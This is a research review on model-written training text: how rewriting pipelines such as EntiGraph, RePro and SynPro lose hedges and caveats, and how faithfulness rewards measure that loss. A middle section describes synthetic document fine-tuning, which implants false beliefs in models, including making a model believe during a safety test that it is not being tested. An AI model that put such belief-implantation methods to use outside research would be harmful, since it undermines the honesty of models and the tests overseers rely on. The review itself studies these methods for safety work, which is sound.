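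| Active Reading | 8B model | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% |
| Active Reading | 70B model | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% |

EntiGraph's main result therefore depends on a writer stronger than the model being trained. In the second run, described in Yang's thesis, the two were about equally capable. As the text grew to 334 million tokens, accuracy rose at the same rate as in the main run, but from a lower starting point. GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the 150 sentences came from the main run, and a weaker writer may well make more errors.

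Active Reading comes closer than EntiGraph to training a model on its own text. The 8B model learned slightly more from text generated by an 8B model than from text generated by the 70B model. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may learn best from text near its own level, but they did not test this.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) did not use a stronger model to write the training text. Its writing model learned from the same corpus as the final model and produced new documents related to existing ones. Of these documents, 15.1% contained a factual error in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one. Real documents had a lower rate. Yang reports that the method still improved the final model's predictions of text despite these errors.

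### Why the gains don't settle the question of caveats

These results are strong evidence that training on model-written text can add to a model's knowledge. One model went from 7% to 66% on difficult questions after training mostly on such text. But the conditions were favourable. The model writing the text had an original document in view every time, the developers mixed in ordinary text, and the process ran once.

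Like the questions that determined SEAL's reward, short factual questions rarely test whether a model has learned a hedge or caveat. One question in the Active Reading paper asks who received a particular award in 2010, and the answer is a name.

Writing about a fact many times can even correct errors in such answers. Suppose a model writes 200 texts that mention the winner, and ten of them each give a different wrong name. The right name appears in 190 texts and each wrong name in only one, so a model trained on all 200 would almost certainly learn the right name.

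Lost hedges don't cancel out in this way because they tend to skew claims in the same direction. As with SEAL's notes, a model that fits its training texts perfectly would drop a hedge as often as those texts do, however many there are. Training on many rewrites would remove scattered errors but keep a consistent bias, such as the shift toward certainty that Belem and colleagues found in several models. The model could therefore keep getting more accurate on short questions without getting better at stating how certain a finding is.

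Researchers could test this directly by asking the same trained models different questions. For each finding, researchers could ask how strong the evidence was, whom it covered and which results went against it, then score the answers against the original document.

### SourceLearn checks its notes and keeps the source

EntiGraph and Active Reading store knowledge in the model's weights, so the model can answer without the documents. *From Knowledge Access to Source Learning* (Fu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces SourceLearn, a system that keeps its notes as text. SourceLearn doesn't change the weights, and the evidence from it covers only the step from source to summary.

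The system first takes notes on a source, such as a set of government web pages or the code of a program. It then rereads the source to find gaps in the notes, and uses practice questions with known answers to find more. Before saving a revision, it checks whether excerpts from the source entail each new note. This should catch a lost hedge, since "may reduce" does not entail "reduces". It also checks whether the revised notes have lost any condition, exception or other detail that the old ones contained. This second check compares the revised notes only with the old ones, so it cannot restore a caveat that the system never wrote down.

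To answer a question, the model receives both the notes and passages retrieved from the source. Fu and colleagues tested SourceLearn on five benchmarks with three models, and it had the best score in 13 of the 15 combinations. It beat retrieval alone by an average of 14.3 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Luna, 13.4 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 4.9 with gpt-oss-120b, although gpt-oss-120b did worse than with retrieval alone on one benchmark. Unlike plain retrieval, SourceLearn also had practice questions, but another method that learned from the same questions gained much less overall.

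The share of notes that stated when they applied rose from about 30% to between 65% and 82%, depending on the source. Few of the other studies measure anything this close to whether caveats survive. The increase shows that a system can add conditions as it revises, but not how many of the source's conditions were still missing.

The checks did not make the notes reliable. An audit compared 120 notes from each stage with the passages they cited. The table gives percentages for three of the sources.

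| Source | First notes, fully supported | Final notes, fully supported | Final notes, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student aid web pages | 79.2 | 63.3 | 13.3 |
| Code of pytest, a testing program | 89.2 | 65.0 | 3.3 |
| Hugging Face documentation | 65.0 | 84.2 | 0.0 |

The remaining notes had support for their main claim but not for every detail. For two of the three sources, the final notes were less well supported than the first ones, even though the system had checked its revisions. Some of these notes may have had support in passages they didn't cite. Outright contradictions made up no more than 1%.

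Fu and colleagues conclude that the notes should not replace the source. The results support this, since the final notes covered only 40% of the claims needed to answer the test questions, up from 23% in the first notes. The retrieved passages can supply some of the missing claims and give the model a chance to detect errors in the notes.

A model trained with EntiGraph can also retrieve the source documents when it answers. With retrieval, it scored 62.6% on the questions about articles and books, compared with 56.2% without retrieval and 60.4% for Llama with retrieval but without EntiGraph training. Retrieval also puts the original hedge back in the model's context, which would be impossible if a developer discarded the documents after training the model on the notes.

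## Rewriting web text for pretraining, with and without a reward for faithfulness

EntiGraph and Active Reading enlarge a chosen collection of documents. Developers also have models rewrite millions of ordinary web pages. People can read only a tiny fraction of the result, so its faithfulness depends on the prompt, the rewriting model and any automatic checks.

Most studies of rewriting web text for pretraining measure how well a model performs after training on the rewrites. RePro and SynPro also reward the rewriting model for faithfulness and compare samples of its rewrites with the sources. The evidence below therefore covers both what changes between source and summary and how training on the summaries affects the model.

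### Half a trillion tokens, chosen by benchmark scores

To make FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues had SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, turn web pages into maths problems, tables, tutorials and FAQs. It wrote 1.35 billion texts in about 14,700 GPU hours. ReWire, a somewhat smaller dataset written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 GPU hours.

The researchers chose these formats based on benchmark scores. Each score comes from a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on an equal mix of rewritten and original text. The table shows average scores for rewrites by Gemma 3 1B.

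| Instruction to the rewriting model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problem with a solution | 15.31 |
| Table with a question about it | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 |
| "Distill" | 13.17 |
| Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| "Summarize" | 13.01 |

For comparison, the pages themselves scored 11.82 without any rewriting, and DCLM, the best existing web collection in the study, scored 13.77.

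The prompt with the best score, which asks the model to turn a web page into a maths problem, is also one of the hardest to follow faithfully. Many pages contain no calculation, so the model has to invent the numbers. The summaries and plain paraphrases, which could in principle be faithful, scored lower than DCLM. A developer who chooses a prompt by benchmark score alone may therefore end up with one that requires the model to add material that isn't in the source.

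Larger rewriting models brought little benefit. Training on maths problems written by Gemma 3 27B gave a score of 14.76, slightly below the score with the 1B version. When the trained model had 6.2 billion parameters, using a 12B rewriting model instead of the 1B one raised the score by only 0.21 points. All four FinePhrase formats did worse without original text in the mixture, and the score for tutorials fell from 14.30 to 12.32. The best mixtures had 60% to 80% rewritten text.

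*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports on more than 1,000 trained models and reaches somewhat different conclusions. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. With a third of the text rewritten, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone, at least in the larger training runs. Training only on rewritten text gave no such speedup. An 8B model produced better training text than a 3B one, but a 70B model did no better than the 8B one, and did worse when it rewrote pages as polished prose.

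The two studies may have found different best mixtures because they measured success differently. The larger study used the loss on held-out text, most of it ordinary prose, which should favour mixtures with plenty of it. The other used benchmarks, which consist largely of questions and should favour text in question-and-answer form. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing general data quality with a match to the benchmarks' format.

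Neither study chose its rewriting methods by how faithful the rewrites were to their sources. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* names hallucination as a risk of large-scale use, and says that auditing the generated text for fairness was outside its scope. Niklaus and colleagues did audit 10,000 outputs per model family, and found that a text in the right format could still have wrong arithmetic or stray from the topic. A rewrite with neither fault can still lose every hedge in the source.

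Developers already use such text in finished models. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) built a German model for phones, described in *From Data to Device*. They had Qwen3-8B rewrite 83.93 billion tokens of web text into 73.33 billion, in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. They attribute the shrinkage to a prompt that asked for compression, and say the rewrites probably omitted repetitive, colloquial and non-educational content. The rewrites could easily have lost caveats too. Qwen3-8B also did poorly in the tests by Ding and colleagues, although those tests covered summaries, not textbook passages.

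### RePro trains the rewriting model

A model may not comply with a prompt that asks for faithfulness. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) instead trained the rewriting model with rewards. Their main experiments had five steps.

1. The researchers sampled 72 billion tokens of web pages that had been through only basic filtering.
2. A small model, either OLMo2 1B or Qwen3 4B, received a page with an instruction to paraphrase it, delete menus and adverts, and add no claims. It wrote eight versions.
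3. A program scored each version. Reinforcement learning then made the versions with above-average scores more likely. The training set had about 41,000 pages.
4. The trained model rewrote the whole sample.
5. A classifier selected the best tenth of the original pages and an equal amount of rewritten text, and a new model trained on both.

The score had four parts. The quality part, with a weight of 3, was the improvement in a rating by DataMan, a small language model that grades text from 1 to 5 on criteria such as coherence and professionalism. The other three parts had a weight of 1 each and rewarded similarity of meaning, an unchanged structure and a length close to the source's.

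A 400-million-parameter model trained on the mixture, with Qwen3 4B as the writer, scored an average of 0.217 over 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.198 when the rewrites came from Qwen3 4B before any reinforcement learning. It was slightly lower, at 0.195, when the writer was rewarded for quality but not for faithfulness.

Yu and Xiong also checked 30,000 rewrites for the key points of their sources and found that the rewrites supported 95% of those points. This check starts from the source, so it can find omissions but not additions. It also depends on what counts as a key point, and hedges and sample sizes might not be counted.

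### SynPro adds a reward for what the model has yet to learn

The same two researchers built SynPro, the system in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, for a developer who has run out of new pages. The model first trains on the available pages and a set of rewrites until it stops improving. The rewriting model is then trained with reinforcement learning and writes a new set from the same pages. The developer adds this set to the old ones and resumes training. The process took three rounds.

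For a source x and a rewrite y, the reward is

r = quality(y) + faithfulness(x, y) + 3 × influence(y)

DataMan again supplies the quality score. The influence score estimates how much a rewrite would help the model in its current state. It is

influence(y) = L(y | M) − L(y | M′)

where L is the loss, M is the current model, and M′ is the same model after training on a reference set of language tasks. If practice on those tasks makes the rewrite easier to predict, training on the rewrite will probably help with the tasks. Calculating it in this direction is much cheaper than training on each rewrite separately.

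The faithfulness score depends on the kind of rewrite. For a paraphrase it is

faithfulness(x, y) = [BERTScore ≥ 0.65] × [same structure] × [length ≤ 1.25 × source]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a paraphrase that fails any condition gets no reward. BERTScore is the average similarity between each word and its closest match in the other text. Another small model, Qwen3 1.7B, compares the texts' structure, such as paragraphs and lists, and is told to ignore their meaning.

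SynPro also reformats each page as up to eight question-and-answer pairs. The pairs share too little wording with the source for the formula to work, so a trained judge, described below, decides whether they are faithful.

### A check on 1,000 unseen documents

Yu and Xiong tested three versions of the writer, OLMo2 1B, on 1,000 pages that had played no part in its reinforcement learning.

| Writer | Paraphrases: average BERTScore | Questions and answers: faithful |
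|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.68 | 34.8% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 0.52 | 55.0% |
| Trained with all rewards | 0.75 | 96.1% |

Before this training, the writer gave wrong or unsupported answers 57.0% of the time. Another 8.2% of its outputs contained questions about something the page did not cover.

The improvement is large, but the judge and BERTScore, which were used to measure it, had also been part of the training reward. As an independent check, the researchers compared the names of people, places and organisations in the questions and answers with those in the source. Recall was above 80% for 76% of the fully trained writer's outputs, compared with 62% before training. This supports a real but smaller gain in faithfulness. The fully trained writer's paraphrases also scored highest on a separate similarity model.

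### What the faithfulness reward did for the trained model

The researchers measured each reward's effect by removing it, pretraining a 400-million-parameter model on the resulting text, and averaging the model's accuracy on nine tests.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 46.75% |
| SynPro, all rewards | 50.27% |
| SynPro without the faithfulness reward | 48.49% |
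| SynPro without the quality reward | 47.92% |
| SynPro without the influence reward | 49.08% |
| Same prompts, writer not trained with rewards | 48.48% |

Removing the faithfulness reward reduced SynPro's gain over repeating the pages by 1.78 percentage points, or about half. This is some of the best evidence that faithfulness helps a model trained on rewrites, and it gives developers a practical reason to care about faithfulness.

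The same table shows that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. When the writer was trained without the faithfulness reward, only 55.0% of the questions and answers in the check were faithful, yet a model trained on such text still beat one trained only on the original pages. For the writer with no reward training, the figure was just 34.8%, but the models trained on the two writers' text had almost identical accuracy.

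The loss in accuracy also varied by test. Without the faithfulness reward, accuracy fell by 6.8 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, but rose slightly on two of the three science tests.

One variant was similar to having a model train on its own rewrites. The writer started from a 400-million-parameter model that had trained only on the original pages and then received instruction training. The new model reached 49.79%. The rewards still came from outside models, and the paper gives no separate faithfulness rate for this writer.

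### From a small writer to a large one

The 57.0% rate comes from a 1-billion-parameter model, and larger models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. In Yang's check of EntiGraph, the sources supported nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's checkable sentences. A faithfulness reward would correct far fewer errors in the output of a model like that, and might improve the trained model's accuracy less.

Small models still matter for much of this rewriting because they need less compute. Yu and Xiong estimate that rewriting 72 billion tokens takes 727 hours of processor time with RePro's 1B model, including its training, and 63,360 hours with ReWire's 70B model. FinePhrase used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and no faithfulness reward. Its rate of unfaithful text could be well below 57%, since SmolLM2's instruction training included rewriting, but the SynPro result is a good reason to measure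 it.

A larger rewriting model can also be unfaithful by adding facts that the source lacks, because it has learned more facts in training. One short web page in RePro's examples lists five facts about Gallipoli, the Turkish peninsula that Allied troops attacked in 1915. ReWire's 70B model turned it into a long essay that included the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the role of Mustafa Kemal and the resignation of Winston Churchill. The page mentions none of these, though the additions are broadly factual.

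The trained models were small as well. SynPro's full method worked for models with up to 2 billion parameters, but the test without the faithfulness reward used only the 400-million-parameter model. The experiments don't show whether a larger model would be better at ignoring scattered errors or more likely to learn them.

### Why a similarity score barely registers a lost "may"

Neither RePro nor SynPro reports how its reward responds to a lost hedge, so the following is an inference from the formula. Suppose a rewrite copies a source of N words but changes one of them, and the new word has a similarity of s to its closest match. If the change doesn't affect the scores of the other words, the average is

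1 − (1 − s)/N

The invented nap study has 33 words, so the average would be 0.97 even if the new word had nothing in common with the old one (s = 0). In a 500-word page, it would be 0.998. Real paraphrases score lower because they change many words, but the missing "may" accounts for very little of the drop.

RePro's threshold of 0.65 makes the problem worse, because a paraphrase that scores 0.66 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.95. Once a paraphrase passes the threshold, the rewriting model gets no extra reward for keeping a hedge. Yu and Xiong chose 0.65 because about two thirds of the rewrites from a prompted model already passed it. Replacing BERTScore with another similarity model left the pretrained model's accuracy almost unchanged, but the replacement would probably have the same weakness.

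In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, BERTScore gave almost the same score to a fair paraphrase and a summary that swapped two speakers' positions. Losing one cautious word should lower the score even less.

The other two conditions don't help, because the structure check ignores meaning and the length limit only stops a rewrite from becoming too long. The table applies SynPro's checks to the four faults in the nap study. Nobody has run this test, so the entries are predictions based on the formulas and the judge's instructions.

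| Fault | Paraphrase check | Question-and-answer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedge ("reduces") | Passes | Depends on how strictly the judge reads "supported" |
| Lost caveat (84 nurses, one hospital) | Passes | Passes, if the answers given are correct |
| Unsupported addition ("by restoring concentration") | Passes, with 36 words where the limit is 41 | Should fail |
| Dropped result (the fourth ward) | Passes | Passes, if no question is about it |

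The examples in the two papers include faults of this kind. On a web page about a job interview, a candidate began an answer about binary numbers with "i THINK". The answer was correct, but RePro's rewrite states it as fact and drops the candidate's uncertainty. The page rose from the 5th to the 98th percentile on the classifier that selects training text, probably because the rewrite also removed clutter and explained the steps.

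RePro's version of the Gallipoli page is far more restrained than ReWire's, and Yu and Xiong present it as strictly adhering to the original. Yet it says the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", though the page mentions no such advances. It also lists the page's death counts as "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded.

In a SynPro example, a page of advice for nervous students says that "it may help to visualize" taking a test calmly, but the rewrite tells the reader to visualize it. The same rewrite also added a hedge, changing "you want to" to "you might want to". RePro kept the hedges "may" in a recipe's warning about salt and "partially" in an abstract about the philosophy of science. A few printed examples can show that these faults pass the checks, but not how common they are.

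The remaining rewards might even favour text that drops hedges. DataMan grades professionalism, and a writer could raise that grade by removing phrases like "i THINK". Under the influence reward, the share of questions asking for a specific fact rose from 45.3% to 54.1% over the rounds, while questions calling for analysis or comparison became rarer. A question about who, when or where seldom leaves room for a caveat in the answer. Whether either reward reduces hedging is untested.

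### A judge that learned from another model

SynPro's question-and-answer judge is Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 verdicts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation, and here it produces a judge that needs little enough compute to score every rewrite during reinforcement learning. The judge's validation accuracy was 95%, which presumably measures agreement with Gemini, since the paper describes no human labels for this task.

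A judge with a 5% error rate is too inaccurate to measure rare faults. If it wrongly rejected 5% of faithful outputs, a perfectly faithful writer would score 95%, and SynPro's writer scored 96.1%. The rise from 34.8% is strong evidence of improvement, but the score can't show whether 1%, 4% or more of the writer's outputs are unfaithful.

As reinforcement learning makes the writer better at satisfying the judge, it also increases the share of remaining errors that the judge can't detect. Suppose that 300 of a writer's 1,000 answers have a wrong fact and another 100 have lost a hedge, and that the judge catches every wrong fact but no lost hedge. It rates 70% of the answers as faithful, when only 60% are. If training then removes all the wrong facts, the judge rates 100% of the answers as faithful, but 100 of them are still missing a hedge.

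The judge may miss lost hedges. Its instructions cover correctness, support from the text and contradictions, but not certainty. In a study by Belem and colleagues, the model that supplied the verdicts often changed the certainty of scientific findings when it paraphrased them. A model that uses "may reduce" and "reduces" interchangeably when it writes might also accept either when it judges. But it might detect changes in other models' text that it would make in its own, so this needs a direct test.

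The writer, the judge and the model that supplied the verdicts come from three different model families, which is safer than letting a model grade itself. They could still share errors, since all three were probably trained on much of the same web text and toward similar ideas of a good answer.

The word "correct" in the instructions creates another risk. If a page contains a false claim, the judge could reject an answer that faithfully repeats it and accept one that corrects it without saying so. The reward would then encourage the kind of reversal that Zahraei and colleagues found in summaries, including when the page was right and the judge was wrong.

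### Reviewing a rewritten corpus

Developers should store each rewrite with its prompt, the version of the model that wrote it, and an identifier for an archived copy of the source page, so that a reviewer can compare the rewrite with its source. In a system like SynPro, which mixes rewrites from several rounds, recording the version also lets developers remove a faulty round without discarding the rest.

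The next step is to compare a sample with the sources, but a random sample is inefficient for checking hedges. Suppose 2% of source sentences contain a hedge and the writer drops half of those hedges. A random sample of 1,000 sentences would include about 20 hedges, and the estimate of how many disappear would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. If the reviewer searches the sources for words such as "may" and "suggests" and draws 400 sentences that contain them, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. The lost hedges would barely change an overall faithfulness score, because they affect only 1% of all sentences.

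For each hedge in the source, the reviewer should record whether the rewrite is more certain, less certain or equally certain. The reviewer should also check whether the rewrite keeps caveats such as sample sizes, populations, time limits and exceptions. To find additions, the reviewer has to start from the rewrite and look for each claim in the source.

To check whether rewrites preserve minority views, a reviewer needs pages with several opinions, such as forum threads and reports of consultations. The reviewer can count how many people hold each position in the source and compare that with what the rewrite conveys. A format limited to eight questions is poorly suited to a thread of 100 comments. Broad measures of similarity are little use here. In a SynPro test that sorted 500 texts into eight clusters by meaning, 99.2% of the paraphrases stayed in their source's cluster, but a thread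 that lost its dissenting comments would probably stay in its cluster too.

All these tests should run before and after any quality filter. RePro's classifier kept only the top tenth of the text, and if it scores confident prose higher, the selected rewrites could have fewer hedges on average than the full set.

Automatic judges can review more text than people could read, as long as they aren't the same judges that supplied the reward. People should label part of the sample first, including deliberately altered rewrites like those of the nap study, so that the developer knows which faults a judge misses. A judge that passes this test could also become part of the reward. SynPro's formula for paraphrases could include another condition, such as [certainty unchanged], so that a paraphrase that turned "may" into "is" would earn no faithfulness reward. This would probably work better than a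 prompt alone, since models in the tests by Belem and colleagues still made many changes in certainty when explicitly told to preserve it.

If the rewrites of one type of page fail the review, the developer can train on the original pages instead. This would lose some of the benefit of rewriting, but perhaps not much if most failures are in medical, scientific or political pages, where hedges and dissent matter most.

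## Whether warnings in training text affect what a model learns

A developer can keep the caveats in a training corpus by checking the rewrites or using the original pages, but a model trained on that corpus may still not learn them. Most of the evidence on the step from summary to trained model concerns notices that a whole document is false, which are a much blunter signal than the word "may".

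### How researchers train a model on a false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as true. Safety researchers use it to put a model in situations they can't easily stage. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts, during a safety test, that it isn't being tested.

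*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests how firmly models adopt such claims. One claim it tests is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has three steps.

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A model plans many kinds of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then writes and revises them.
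3. A training program fine-tunes another model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and tested 24 false claims, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others, which the researchers call egregious, contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

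A model can repeat a claim without applying it elsewhere, so the researchers measured what they call depth of belief in three ways. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the claim, for instance by telling the model that it had just trained on something false, or by having a second model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and checked how they classified the implanted claim.

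The plausible claims usually passed all three tests. The model often abandoned the egregious ones when challenged, and the classifiers were less likely to classify them as true. With the number of documents fixed, more varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones. EntiGraph and Active Reading rely on the same kind of variety, so an error repeated throughout their output could become just as well integrated.

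### Documents that announce they are false

The researchers then added warnings to the training documents. The shortest described each text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer one also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Another said the document came from "Makebelievistan".

| Training text | Plausible claims | Egregious claims |
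|---|---|---|
| Documents with a short or long warning | Little or no drop in belief | Belief fell |
| Chats with a warning in the question or the answer | No drop | Belief fell |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | Large drop on one test | No belief |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend | No belief | No belief |

When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified the warning and classified the documents as false. Training on the same documents still led it to output the plausible claims as fact.

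Only the instruction to pretend made a large difference. In the chat version, the system prompt contained the false story, a label marking it as false, and the instruction "you must pretend as if these facts are true". When the researchers removed this prompt after training, the model no longer asserted any of the claims. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

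A simpler possible explanation is that the system prompt contained the false story, so the model could predict the answers in the chats by copying from the prompt and had less need to store the story in its weights. But the longer warning also summarised the story and had little effect on plausible claims, which counts against copying as the whole explanation.

Warnings helped most with egregious claims, which the model already had strong reasons to reject. This is a problem for summaries, because a tentative medical finding is usually plausible, and the caveat may be the model's only sign that the evidence is weak.

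Penman (2026) made a similar comparison in *Epistemic Goggles* with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. He trained it on the same false documents with and without opening and closing notices that the content was untrue. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The table shows the percentage of answers that identified the content as fictional.

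| Documents | No notices | With notices |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeran, about 10,000 documents | 22 | 22 |
| Dentist, about 10,000 documents | 30 | 0 |
| Novelists, 20 training steps | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed, 20 training steps | 7 | 12 |

The notices helped slightly in one set out of four. The drop from 30% to 0% probably overstates any harm, because the 30% figure has a margin of error of 20 points. This is a single-author preprint on one small model, but it agrees with the earlier result. In the earlier study, a warning that only slowed the learning of a claim might no longer have had a visible effect after 40,000 documents. That explanation is less likely for Penman's results, because the training runs were short.

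### Why a warning can drop out

The usual training loss suggests why a model might learn a claim without its warning. If w is the warning and x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the document below it, the loss on the document is

− Σₜ log p(xₜ | w, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The warning appears in the formula only as context. Training raises the probability of the claim when the warning is present, but the formula does not specify the probability when it is absent. A model could therefore fit the formula by learning either that text says Sheeran won after a warning like this, or that Sheeran did win. These two lessons lead to different answers when a user later asks about Sheeran without the warning. The experiments suggest that fine-tuning tends to teach the model that Sheeran won.

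Penman wonders whether the warning has less effect than the document because it is so much shorter. Slocum and colleagues' results give this idea little support, since their longer, more specific warning worked no better on plausible claims than the short one.

I expect a model to learn a hedge inside a sentence better than a warning at the top of the page, at least when it completes a similar sentence. In "A 20-minute nap during the night shift may reduce medication errors", the model has to predict "may", so training directly raises the probability of the hedge at that point. A caveat in a separate paragraph on limitations is more like the warning. The model may learn to write it there, but a short answer about naps could end before reaching it.

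The same reasoning applies to some summaries that count as faithful. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, a summary could report a false claim in full and add a separate disclaimer. Such a summary serves a reader well, but as training text it closely resembles the documents in these experiments, as does a scientific paper with a retraction notice above it.

### How far the comparison reaches

The warnings in these experiments contradicted the documents below them, which presented the claim as true for hundreds of words. A faithful summary with a hedge has no such contradiction. "This is false" and "this may be true" also require different answers from a model, which could fail to learn one and still learn the other.

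The scoring would have missed some kinds of caution. Slocum and colleagues used a judge to decide whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and they discarded ambiguous answers. If a warning had made the model say that cakes might need 450°F but that it wasn't sure, that answer could have been discarded. Penman counted answers that called the content fictional, so a mild hedge would not have counted there either.

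Slocum and colleagues also used an unusually large amount of text, about 20 million tokens for each claim, and belief typically appeared after 1 to 5 million. Even Active Reading generated far less text about each Wikipedia article, and ordinary pretraining data contains even less about most findings. Both studies of warnings fine-tuned finished models, so their results may not hold for pretraining.

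Older experiments show that models can learn to use signals of reliability. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and other training examples agreed more often with one source. The fine-tuned models learned to follow that source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) used random strings as source labels. One label marked reliable statements in the first stage of training, and the model then absorbed new statements more strongly if they carried that label.

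Slocum and colleagues, however, found that it made no difference whether they credited their false claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all. One possible explanation is that the training data in the older experiments showed how reliable each label was, while the data in the later one gave no such evidence about the warnings or institutions. If so, a model could learn how far to trust claims containing "may" from a corpus in which hedged claims turn out wrong more often than plain ones. Rewriting that adds and removes hedges haphazardly would weaken that pattern, making hedges less informative even in the sentences it left alone, though nobody has tested this.

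No published study seems to have trained matched models on hedged and unhedged versions of the same claims. The nearest evidence concerns how often models hedge in general. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that small models hedged no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, and attributes how often they hedged to the style of their training text. But the models differed in much more than style, and some of the tests used only five questions of each kind. Even if the explanation is right, a model that has learned a cautious style might attach "may" to the wrong findings.

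### Confident errors after accurate training

A model can also become overconfident when its training text contains no errors. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and none could be inferred from the others.

The models first learned how common each answer was across the population. Progress then stalled before they learned which answers belonged to which names. At about the same time as they learned this, they began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in any of the biographies.

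The researchers detected this by comparing the models' loss with that of an ideal model that uses only the general statistics. If four birthplaces are equally common, the ideal model gives each a probability of 1/4 for an unfamiliar person, and its average loss is log 4, or about 1.39. A model that gives one place 85% and the others 5% each has an average loss of about 2.29, because it usually gives the 85% to the wrong place. In the experiment, the models' loss for unfamiliar people similarly rose above the ideal model's. The models were still less confident about these people than about those they had trained on, so their confidence was still somewhat useful.

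Every biography was correct within its invented world, so false statements and lost hedges can't explain the errors. A model trained on perfectly faithful summaries of many drug trials could make the same kind of error, answering confidently about a trial it has never encountered.

Fine-tuning the models on new people also erased much of their knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, when the models had learned very little about the new ones. The loss was greater with more new people. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared rarely in the original training did not cause this loss, and it raised accuracy on them from around 50% to nearly 70%.

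Zucchet and colleagues trace the damage mainly to the feed-forward layers, where the model stores associations between names and facts. Attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model draws on, barely changed, and a toy network without attention behaved similarly.

Replay (mixing old training examples with the new ones) did not prevent the initial drop, but it helped the models recover and reduced the final loss of knowledge. This supports adding ordinary text, as EntiGraph does, though the default model in these experiments had only 44 million parameters and the facts it learned were unusually simple.

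Benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false claim got worse at telling the real things from the fictional ones, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics did not measurably change.

### Teaching a caveat through answers

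Unless another document supplies a caveat, the summary has to preserve it, but the results on warnings suggest that this may not be sufficient.

Training on cautious answers seems to work better than training on documents with warnings. Penman tested in-context distillation, in which one copy of a model is told that the documents are fictional and answers questions about them, and a second copy trains to match those answers without receiving the instruction. The second copy identified the content as fictional in 95% of answers about Sheeran and 100% in the dentist set. Penman's own method, Goggles, uses a small trained module to alter the weight updates as the model learns from unlabelled documents. It reached 76% to 94% across the four sets. Treating a whole document as fictional suits one that is false throughout, but a summary with one uncertain finding among several solid ones would need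 a more selective method.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tuned models on answers with hedges, and the choice of hedging words hardly affected the results. The hedges reflected the model's own confidence, which may not match the strength of the evidence in a source.

For summaries, a developer could give a model the source text and have it answer questions such as "How strong is the evidence that naps reduce errors?", then train on both the answers and the summary. Nobody seems to have tried this with hedged findings.

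## What is lost when rewriting or training is repeated

Repeated rewriting and repeated training lose different things, although people compare both to a game of telephone. A fixed model that repeatedly rewrites a document changes what that document conveys, while training each new model on the previous one's output changes how often things appear across a whole body of text and can make rare ones disappear.

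The experiments on repeated rewriting perform the step from source to summary many times, while those on repeated training cover the step from one model generation to the next.

### A hundred translations there and back

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and 2024 BBC news. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the English version into claims and checked them against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports.

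One news article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After two rounds the story was nearly intact, but after ten the fine was in dollars and had been given to a bus. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, which had caused an explosion.

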